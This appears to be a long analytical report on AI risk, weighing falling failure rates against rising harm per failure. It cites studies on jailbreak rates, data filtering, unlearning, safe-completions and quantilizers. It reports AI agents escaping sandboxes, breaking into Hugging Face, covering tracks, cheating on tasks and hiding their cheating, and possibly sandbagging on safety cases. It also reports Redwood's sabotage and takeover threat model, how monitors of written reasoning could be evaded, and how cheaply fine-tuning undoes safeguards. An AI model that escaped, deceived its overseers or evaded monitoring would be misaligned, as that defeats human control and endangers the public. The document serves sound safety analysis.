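Bias is how far the model's average behavior is from the correct behavior, so a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal has a large bias. Variance is how much the behavior changes from one run to the next. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. Suppose an older model has an error of 0.30, of which 0.20 is variance, and a newer one has an error of 0.15, of which 0.12 is variance. Error-incoherence rises from 67% to 80%, although the newer model has less bias and less variance.

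Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across all the tasks they measured. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as incoherent or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

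The OpenAI incident fits this prediction only in part. The agents got in each other's way, disagreed about tactics and acted on instructions they had no reason to trust. But they worked for days, through many steps, toward access that would help them with the benchmark, which random error would not produce. Hägele and colleagues tested older models on exam questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, so their results are an uncertain guide to what a group of agents does over a week.

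Incoherence would not necessarily make containment easier. If 500 agents all try the same weak point, they learn no more than one agent would, whereas varied behavior leads them to check many more points. A single success is enough when they can share it.

Direct evidence of strategic intent is sparse. The blog post *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich* relays two findings from Anthropic's tests of early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. After one escape, the model posted details of its method on obscure public websites, although nobody had asked it to. That was reckless, but it suggests the model wasn't trying to hide the escape. The models did cover their tracks in some interactions, but in fewer than 0.001% of them. In the later incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. But when researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, it admitted possible harm more readily if they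 said that no outside observer would see the answers.

AISI found that models often did not acknowledge their cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. An operator therefore can't rely on asking a model what it did. The finding does not establish an intent to deceive, because some of the models may have misunderstood the rules.

Strategic intent makes little difference to whether a sandbox contains an agent, because an agent that is only trying to get a benchmark answer may search for the same gaps as one trying to escape human control. Intent matters more for detection. OpenAI's agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, and OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which reads that reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning could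 have got past that monitor too.

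## Whether fewer failures make up for greater harm

A more capable model can do more damage when it fails and still cause less total harm if it fails rarely enough. Whether total harm falls depends on how fast the failure rate drops compared with how fast use and harm given a failure grow.

### When expected harm rises

Let C stand for capability. Suppose that as C grows, the failure rate falls in proportion to C^−a, harm given a failure rises in proportion to C^b, and the number of uses grows in proportion to C^c. Expected harm is the product of the three, so it changes in proportion to

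C^(b + c − a)

Expected harm therefore rises with capability when b + c is greater than a, and falls when b + c is less than a.

These smooth curves are only an illustration. Nobody has measured the three exponents, and a real failure rate can jump when a developer changes how a model is trained. The size of each exponent also depends on the scale used for capability, which has no natural unit. Measuring capability by the square of C would halve all three exponents, but it would not change whether b + c exceeds a.

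Suppose one model fails once in 1,000 tasks and each failure does 1 unit of harm. The next model fails once in 4,000 tasks, but each failure does 5 units. Expected harm per 1,000 tasks rises from 1 unit to 1.25. If people also give the new model 10,000 tasks in the time they gave the old one 1,000, expected harm over that time rises to 12.5 units. To keep it at 1 unit, the new model would have to fail no more than once in 5,000 tasks at the old level of use, or once in 50,000 at the new one.

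The relevant figure is 1.25 for someone deciding whether to hand over a single task and 12.5 for a regulator worried about total damage. But part of that 12.5 may replace harm that would have happened anyway, because people and older software also make mistakes. If the 9,000 extra tasks used to cause 0.5 units of harm per 1,000, total harm was already 5.5 units before the switch, and the net increase is 7 units instead of 11.5. Expected harm also leaves out the benefits of the extra use.

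### How one large loss can outweigh the rest

Suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 failures cost $1,000 each and the remaining one costs $1 billion. The average loss is about $101,000, and the single large loss accounts for 99% of the total. A new version that halved the number of ordinary failures would cut the failure rate almost in half but lower expected harm by only about 0.5%.

Testers would probably not see the large loss. If they examined 1,000 failures, they would have a 90% chance of missing it, and they would then estimate the average loss per failure at $1,000, about 100 times too low. They would need to examine about 30,000 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one large loss.

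Safety training that removes common mistakes could leave rare disasters just as likely. A falling failure rate is therefore good evidence of falling expected harm only if the worst failures are also becoming rarer.

### Whether failure rates are falling

In the simulated customer-service job that Rabanser and colleagues used, each company's most capable model broke the rules least often. Misaligned use also fell sharply in Anthropic's Siren test.

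Other recent results suggest that the rate depends heavily on who built the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI testing company Gray Swan, includes these results for models it reported on in mid-November 2026. The first two columns give the chance that a single attempt to get around the safeguards gets help with a weapon. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks on which an agent cheated.

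| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Another Google model from the same month, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs, about 23 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Even the lowest rates offer limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times at a 1.4% success rate would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

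Developers also differ in how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from their models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, according to estimates in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Someone who wants to misuse AI can choose among models, so the failure rate that matters most for misuse may be that of the least protected model that is capable enough for the task, which an industry average would hide.

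Some evidence suggests that capability can even raise the failure rate. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) had small groups of agents do jobs such as planning trips or writing software. One agent in each group secretly tried to persuade the others to take a harmful action, such as buying something without permission. It succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the model, and more capable models were more likely to go along. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agents carried out the action, so part of the difference between models may be that some weaker ones tried the action but lacked the ability to finish it.

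A good result for one model also doesn't guarantee a good result for the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an early variant of that model with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. Earlier models tested this way had refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, but this variant rarely did. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would not have encountered this gap unless the filters also failed.

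Failure rates seem to fall where developers work to reduce them, but capability alone does not lower them. Greater capability may help with honest mistakes, since a better model is less likely to misread an instruction. For misuse and deliberate rule-breaking, the exponent a mostly reflects how much safety work a developer does, while b comes largely from the same skills that make the model useful. If the developer stopped that work, these failures would probably stop becoming rarer as capability grew, but the harm from each would keep rising.

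### Redwood's three reasons

So far, "failure" has meant anything from a wrong refund to a stolen database. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, focuses on the worst kind, in which a model strategically deceives its developers and works against them. Redwood gives three reasons why this risk grows, and they affect different parts of expected harm.

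More capable models are more likely to become severely misaligned without anyone noticing, which raises the likelihood of a failure. Redwood expects them to do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read, and to get more of their skill from types of training that make misalignment more likely.

Redwood also expects people to use capable models more, give them wider access and check their work less. These changes affect all three parts of the formula. Heavier use creates more opportunities for failure, and wider access makes each failure more damaging. Weaker checking lets more bad actions through and gives the model longer to act before anyone stops it.

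The remaining reason is that a capable model is better at causing trouble once it tries, which raises harm given a failure. In Redwood's breakdown, a model might quietly sabotage its company's computer security or safety research while doing its assigned job, or escape the company's control. Taking power after an escape would be harder still, because the model would have to outcompete humans.

Redwood expects models with a more than 5% chance of severe misalignment to arrive well before the overall risk is as bad as a 3% chance of an AI takeover. During that period, a model might have harmful goals but lack the skill or access to pursue them. Redwood is less confident of this order if models keep reasoning in writing that people can follow, because severe misalignment might then become plausible only after models are very capable and widely trusted.

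The author also roughly guesses that the risk would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover for models that triple the pace of AI research and development, 5% for models that speed it up tenfold, and 25% for models that can only just fully automate it. The author calls these guesses very uncertain. They assume that the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment, so the hundredfold rise is what safety work would have to offset, not a forecast of what will happen if companies do that work.

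Redwood's expectation that misalignment will become more likely is consistent with the falling rates in Siren, because a single failure rate combines many kinds of failure. Reckless use of a stray password could become rarer while deliberate sabotage became more common, and if sabotage did far more damage, expected harm would still rise.

### A crash test for AI

An AI equivalent of the fixed-speed barrier test would make the failure happen and then hold steady everything else that affects the damage:

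1. Assume the failure. Testers switch off the safeguards and tell the model to do the harmful thing, so its willingness plays no part.
2. Fix the access. Every model gets the same tools, credentials and network connections.
3. Fix the running time and the budget.
4. Fix the target, including its defenses and backups.
5. Measure the damage over many runs, in money lost or computers taken over, and report the worst runs along with the average.

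SCONE-bench already does most of this for theft from smart contracts. Insurers do something similar on paper. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the U.S. government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Pricing can cover disasters that nobody could safely stage, but it produces estimates instead of observations.

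When a test fixes the model's willingness, access, time and target, the main thing that still varies is the model's skill. The test then largely measures dangerous capability, and a model's score will tend to get worse as the model improves. Better brakes don't change a car's score in a barrier crash test, but an AI developer that makes its model better at programming will probably also make it better at breaking into computers.

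For that reason, the score can mislead people who treat it as an overall safety rating. Suppose model A goes along with one harmful request in 100 and steals $100,000 on average when it does. Model B goes along with one in 10,000 and steals $1 million. The crash test makes B look ten times as dangerous, but expected harm per harmful request is $1,000 for A and $100 for B. B is safer unless it receives more than ten times as many harmful requests as A.

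The score would stop getting worse with capability once a model took everything within reach, and it would be the same for every model if the assumed failure were an accident like the one at PocketOS.

A bigger weakness is that testers can stage only the failures they think of. Since 1975, nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of a reactor disaster by breaking it down into smaller failures and combining their probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that this method depends on listing in advance the ways a system can fail. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, where no such list is complete. Carmakers also face surprises, but decades of crash records show them which collisions are common.

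The test fixes the model's access, so it also misses the extra damage that results when people trust a better model with more access. Running it at several levels of access would show how quickly damage grows with access. A test on one agent would also miss what happened at OpenAI, where agents told each other how to escape their sandboxes.

An easier but partial measure is to grade each failure by how serious it is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed doing this for jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the grade would reflect how much capability the method gives the user, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. Capability gain affects the harm given a failure, but ease of deployment mostly affects how often failures happen. A single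 combined grade would therefore mix severity with frequency again, as a car's star rating does when it covers both braking and crash protection.

### Putting numbers on misuse

A full estimate of expected harm also needs to include how many people attempt an attack and how often. The most detailed published attempt for AI is Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The project, led by the risk-management group SaferAI, covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, it calculates

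expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If an attack has eight steps and each succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have, the whole attack succeeds about 17% of the time. If each step succeeds 90% of the time instead, the whole attack succeeds about 43% of the time. A model that helps a little at every step can therefore greatly increase the chance that the attack succeeds.

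To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues took the hardest task a model could complete on a security benchmark and asked how that level of skill would change each of the four numbers. Nine human experts answered for one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies. For all nine kinds of attack, the researchers had an AI model answer in the roles of five experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

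With the best AI of autumn 2025, expected losses were higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. They were generally higher still with an imagined AI that could do every task on the benchmarks. Greater capability raised losses through all four numbers. None of the four consistently contributed the most, and attempts per attacker never did. So AI increased both the number of attacks and the harm per attempt.

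Murray and colleagues divide such a rise in expected loss among its factors by comparing their logarithms, which add up because the factors multiply. As an invented example, suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts per attacker by 1.2, the chance of success by 2 and damage by 1.25. Expected loss then rises 4.5-fold. The chance of success accounts for 46% of the rise, attackers for 27%, damage for 15% and attempts per attacker for 12%. Harm given a failure, which combines the chance of success and damage, rises 2.5-fold, while the total number of attempts rises 1.8-fold.

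The actual estimates are much less certain than this arithmetic. For ransomware against small companies, human experts expected a far larger increase than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human experts also gave more weight to extreme losses at higher levels of capability. AI seemed to reduce losses in two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

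Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, either because they have got around the safeguards or because they have modified a model that anyone can download. The failure rate is in effect 100%, so the project is an assumed-failure test with real-world attack numbers added. This assumption is the main limitation for judging whether fewer failures can make up for greater harm, because the project can't show how much a better safeguard would help. Multiplying the result by the share of attackers who get past the safeguards would be a start, but it would overstate the benefit if those who failed switched to a downloadable model.

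Other researchers have proposed different methods, and there is no agreed standard. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, drew on a workshop with 22 experts to compare SaferAI's approach with one that sets limits on risk using a Bayesian network, a map of how the probability of each event depends on others. They concluded that questions about evidence and validation remain open for both. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act already tells the largest developers to estimate risk with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define them.

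### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Even a good estimate of expected harm doesn't settle how much harm is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways to set a limit. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. Under U.S. aviation rules, for instance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold is a level of skill, such as being able to help a novice make a known weapon, beyond which a developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.

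A capability threshold limits only one of the factors that determine expected harm, so the right threshold also depends on how often the model fails and how much people use it. Suppose a regulator allows 10 units of harm a month from a model that people use for 10,000 tasks a month. If the model fails once in 4,000 tasks, it fails 2.5 times a month, so each failure can do at most 4 units of harm. The newer model in the earlier example does 5 units per failure and would be over the limit. If it failed only once in 5,000 tasks, it would just meet the limit with no change in capability.

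Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, because they limit what people care about. But estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that a company could not safely base a decision on them alone, and a fixed limit would give it a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies choose a risk threshold first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those, which are easier to test.

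Companies have adopted capability thresholds without clearly setting a limit on risk first. OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company partial credit for this definition but finds no explicit link between it and the capability thresholds. The definition also covers only severity, while a limit on risk would need to include what chance of such an event is too high.

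Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses both likelihood and harm, but largely in words. It argues, for example, that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that one kind of severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Readers can't multiply such phrases. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after security incidents involving its models, Anthropic raised its rating for hazards such as models tampering with an organization's systems from "very low" to "low". The change suggests that a developer's own estimate of risk can rise even as it works to make failures rarer, but readers can't tell whether the estimate rose by 10% or tenfold.

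The choice of baseline also matters. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes companies for comparing each new model with existing AI rather than with a world without AI, because a series of increases that each look acceptable can add up to an unacceptable risk. If each new model raised expected harm per task by 25%, as in the earlier example, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases expected harm per task would be more than nine times as high.

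## Limits on harm built into the model

Carmakers made crashes less harmful partly by changing the car itself, for example by adding crumple zones, which work whatever caused the crash. AI developers might similarly be able to build a model whose failures stay mild while its other skills improve. If they can, the argument fails at its last step, because the limit on harm would not have to come from outside the model.

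### Too weak to do much harm

A golf cart does little damage in a crash because it can't go fast. Similarly, a weak AI model can do little harm because its capabilities are limited, and a developer who can show this hardly needs safeguards.

Safety researchers call this an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as the claim that a system is "not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to". Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, explain how a developer would support such an argument. Testers list the plans that users or the model could follow to cause a catastrophe if nothing held them back. They then design simpler tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do, and train the model on these tasks so that a low score reflects a lack of skill rather than reluctance. If the model still can't do them, it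 presumably couldn't carry out the plans either.

In late 2024, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* reported that developers were relying mainly on arguments that their models lacked the ability to cause serious harm. Under the plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind adds protections against misuse only when tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's 2025 case for Claude Opus 4 also rested partly on inability, along with the model's behavior and safeguards. The company was moderately confident that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage.

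The argument will stop holding because it depends on models lacking skills that developers keep improving. Clymer and colleagues predicted that developers would stop relying on inability and turn to control, meaning outside measures that stop a capable model from doing harm, and later to evidence that the model can be trusted. This shift has begun. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered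 gains in capability.

A model that passes nearly every task in a test isn't necessarily able to cause a catastrophe, but the test can't measure how much further its skills go. A developer can therefore lose the evidence that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe well before the model becomes dangerous. Harder tests restore that evidence only until models pass them too.

Tests also give weaker assurance than they seem to, because failing a task doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill. It may have underperformed on purpose or do better with other tools. DeepMind made a safety case that its model lacked the stealth and self-knowledge needed to scheme against its developers, and outside reviewers raised the possibility that the model had underperformed on purpose. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concludes that watching a model's behavior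 cannot, by itself, give enough assurance for a high-stakes release. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a version of that safety case rebuilt around control and finds "a strong case" for dropping the inability argument.

A developer can also keep using the argument by raising the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new threshold may be sensible, but it allows more harm per failure than the old one did.

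### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer may be able to keep a model weak in one field while it improves in others. One method is to filter the data used in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. Another is unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge the model already has. If either method works, someone who gets past the safeguards to misuse the model can get little dangerous knowledge from it. That lowers harm given a failure, even if the model never refuses.

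In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known test of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after searching the training text for terms related to biological threats. About 8% of the main training documents contained enough of these terms to be flagged, and the strictest filter removed them all. A milder version used a second model to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

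The filtered models did no better than guessing on one set of questions about hazardous biology, but they did as well as an unfiltered model in unrelated subjects. The questions are a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, so the result does not directly measure how much the models would help someone make a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. Anyone can do this to a model whose weights (its parameters) are available to download. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

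That is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps cost little to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text. Collecting that text may be the main obstacle. The dataset O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

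### Whether filtering keeps up with capability

Filtering training data seems to have a larger effect on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering individual tokens did less damage to nearby subjects such as biology than filtering whole documents. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

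Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in models that learn from protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

This is the best evidence that a built-in limit can hold as capability grows. But the filtered models still improved at the viral task, so gains in general skill carried over to the forbidden subject at about a third of the usual rate. In the earlier formula, filtering would reduce b, the exponent for harm given a failure, but not to zero.

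Restoring the lost skill also cost more in larger models, but even for the largest protein model, Maiwald and colleagues did it with about $80 of computing.

These models are all far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may be better at learning from whatever the filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether models that learn more from less text need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous skills can emerge from harmless data.

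Unlearning has done worse than token filtering. A common unlearning method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal response to a dangerous topic while trying to leave other topics alone. The model then looks ignorant, but in Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical knowledge took one-thirteenth as much text after RMU as after token filtering. RMU also did worse relative to filtering as models grew. Shah and colleagues say that removing a dangerous capability entirely has so far been technically "elusive" and might do too much damage to legitimate uses.

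Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined the two ideas. They filtered medical documents from the training data, then after every 50 steps of pretraining added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. Undoing this in a model with about 1 billion parameters took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from 3-fold in their smallest model to 20-fold in this one. Still, 2.09 million tokens is about as long as 20 books and about one ten-thousandth of the text the model had trained on.

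Another approach is to store sensitive knowledge in parts of the model that the developer can remove. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model and steered what it learned about subjects such as virology and cybersecurity into them. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data from the start. One training run could therefore produce versions with different knowledge for different users. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with enough data could partly restore the removed knowledge.

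### Information supplied at the time of use

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave their models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. An agent with a search tool could find such text itself.

Letting a model read documents that contain the filtered information may not add much harm when the information is a simple fact, since a person who can find the right document can also read it, as Zhang and colleagues' virology problem suggested. Harder projects depend on combining many documents, spotting errors and adapting a method to the available equipment. A more capable model should be better at all of this, so filtering training data probably protects less as general reasoning improves, even if the model remembers no more of the filtered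 material.

O'Brien and colleagues could stop a model from using supplied information with circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts the model's processing of a harmful topic. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking wore off quickly under fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. Combining the two protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the answer.

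Filtering works best against failures that depend on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues point to other studies in which filtering did not reliably stop models from writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. A model needs little specialist knowledge to have these tendencies, or to delete the wrong folder when acting as an agent.

### Partial answers instead of refusals

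OpenAI has tried to make its models' failures less harmful. Its older training taught models either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending mainly on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues show the weakness of this approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), using a question about the wiring needed to set off a firework igniter from a distance. The model o3 gave full details when the question sounded technical and refused when it sounded malicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

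The newer method, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead. During training, each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s

Suppose the reward is a response's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. A full set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. If the overview includes one detail too many, it might score 0.7 on both, for a reward of 0.49. Training therefore favors the safe overview, but it also favors the overview with one detail too many over the full instructions.

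Yuan and colleagues measured how harmful the remaining failures were after the new training. They had an AI model grade the harm of each unsafe answer to 620 prompts related to biological risk. Among o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% were of moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training.

This comparison is the closest published counterpart to a crashworthiness result because it looks only at cases where the model has already failed. It also counts against the claim that harm given a failure must rise with capability, since GPT-5 Thinking is the more capable model and its failures were less severe. But the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. To isolate the effect of that training, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the safety training method, and severity shifted in the same direction.

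The share of failures that are severe can fall without severe failures becoming rarer. Suppose a model gives 100 unsafe answers, 40 of them severe, and new training turns 60 of its refusals into partial answers that are mildly unsafe. The severe share drops from 40% to 25%, but there are still 40 severe answers. Something like this may have happened with openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, where the new training led to slightly more failures in the matched pair, probably mild ones. It does not explain the biology results well. On those prompts, the matched models were about equally safe overall and GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3, so severe answers must have become rarer too.

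Human reviewers broadly agreed with the AI grader. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior without seeing OpenAI's rules. The proportion of answers they rated clearly unsafe was 33% lower with the new training in the matched pair, and 50% lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. These figures cover all answers, so they reflect both fewer failures and milder ones.

The comparison with a car no longer holds when the training fails completely. Unlike a seat belt, which works even if the driver has made a terrible mistake, a partial answer depends on the same model that has just misjudged what is safe. The method reduces harm when the model goes slightly too far. If an attacker gets the model to ignore its safety training, it probably also stops leaving out details, and what the attacker gets then depends on the model's knowledge. The prompts came from ChatGPT traffic, so they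 represent ordinary users better than determined attackers. Jin and colleagues saw no fall in severity across commercial models.

### Choosing less than the best action

Another group of proposals limits how hard a system pursues its goal. An agent that always picks the action with the highest score will pick a disastrous one if a flaw in the scoring ranks it first. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which instead chooses at random from a set of high-scoring actions.

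A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution P, which gives the probability of each action if, say, a careful person were doing the job. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution and picks from that part at random. Discarding the rest makes each remaining action more likely by a factor of 1/q. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing action a, then

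Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a full definition that also handles ties. Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which can't be negative. The expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so

expected harm under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ P(a)c(a)/q = (expected harm under P)/q

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose a careful person would choose among 10,000 plans with equal probability, and one plan does $20,000 of damage while the others do none. The expected harm from the person's choice is $2. The quantilizer picks at random from the 100 best-scoring plans. If the harmful plan is among them, it has a 1% chance of being chosen, so the expected harm is $200, which equals the bound. If the harmful plan ranked first, a system that always took the top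 plan would do $20,000 of damage every time.

The bound holds whatever the score measures. Even if a misuser ranked the plans by how much damage they did, expected harm could not exceed $200. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is fairly safe even if nobody knows which apple is bad. A quantilizer makes harmful actions less likely than they would be if the agent always took the top-scoring action, but it does not reduce the harm an action does once chosen.

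The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where that distribution would come from. One candidate is a language model that imitates people. It could write 100 answers and pick the one with the best score. An answer can be picked only if it is among the 100, so its chance of being picked is at most 100 times its original probability, the same bound as q = 0.01. But if the model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing an answer that causes a $1 billion disaster, that adds $1,000 to the expected harm of each choice before selection, and up to $100,000 after it.

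Long tasks weaken the bound further. If an agent quantilizes each action separately, the factors multiply. At q = 0.01, two actions can make a harmful sequence 10,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and ten actions can make it 10²⁰ times as likely. Choosing among complete plans avoids the multiplication, but the agent then can't respond to events along the way without choosing again.

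The method also limits performance. With q = 0.01, the agent's typical plan is about as good as the best 1% of those the trusted person would produce. To find a plan the person would produce once in a million tries, q has to be a millionth, and the bound rises to a million times the person's expected harm. The guarantee can hold as capability grows, but only if people give up much of what the extra capability could do for them. Shah and colleagues expect limits on optimization to reduce performance significantly and don't expect them to be worth it.

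Designers could also subtract a penalty for side effects from an agent's score:

score = progress on the task − λ × side effects

A large λ, the weight on the side-effect penalty, makes the agent cautious, and a very large one makes it do nothing. The main difficulty is measuring side effects. A penalty based on the number of changed files would be larger for clearing 1,000 temporary files than for deleting one vital database. With a good measure, the penalty could make accidents rarer and milder, but it would give little protection against misuse, where the harm is the task itself.

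### When the training itself fails

Training can fail to produce the behavior a developer wants, or someone who wants to misuse a downloaded model can retrain it to remove that behavior. The methods differ in how reliable they would be.

| Limit | Main effect | If safety training fails or a misuser undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| General weakness | Less harm per failure | Holds until the model improves |
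| Filtered training data | Less harm per failure in the filtered subject | Holds if the model only ignores its safety training; fine-tuning or supplied documents can get around it |
| Unlearning | Less harm per failure in the chosen subject | A little fine-tuning restores the knowledge |
| Safe-completions | Milder failures, and often fewer | Probably lost with the rest of the safety training |
| Quantilizer | Fewer extreme actions | Holds only if a separate program makes the choice and the trusted distribution is still sound |
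| Side-effect penalty | Fewer and milder accidents | Lost if the model never learned to avoid side effects |

A quantilizer that runs as a separate program is partly a limit outside the model, because the model proposes actions and the program chooses among them. If a developer instead trained the model to behave like a quantilizer, the guarantee would depend on whether the training worked.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model is the closest equivalent to a crumple zone, because it limits the damage even when the model is willing to help a misuser. It is most practical when few customers need that knowledge, as with methods for making a virus more transmissible. Breaking into a company network mostly takes programming, knowledge of ordinary software and persistence. An agent needs the same skills to fix a customer's server, so a developer could not filter them out without making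 the model much less useful.

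## Limits on harm placed outside the model

As with a model's skill at programming, people pay for the same property that makes an explosive dangerous. A quarry needs the blast, so safety rules leave the explosive as it is and keep people away from it.

### Explosives and pathogens

To protect people from the blast of stored explosives, regulators require a distance of

D = K × W^(1/3)

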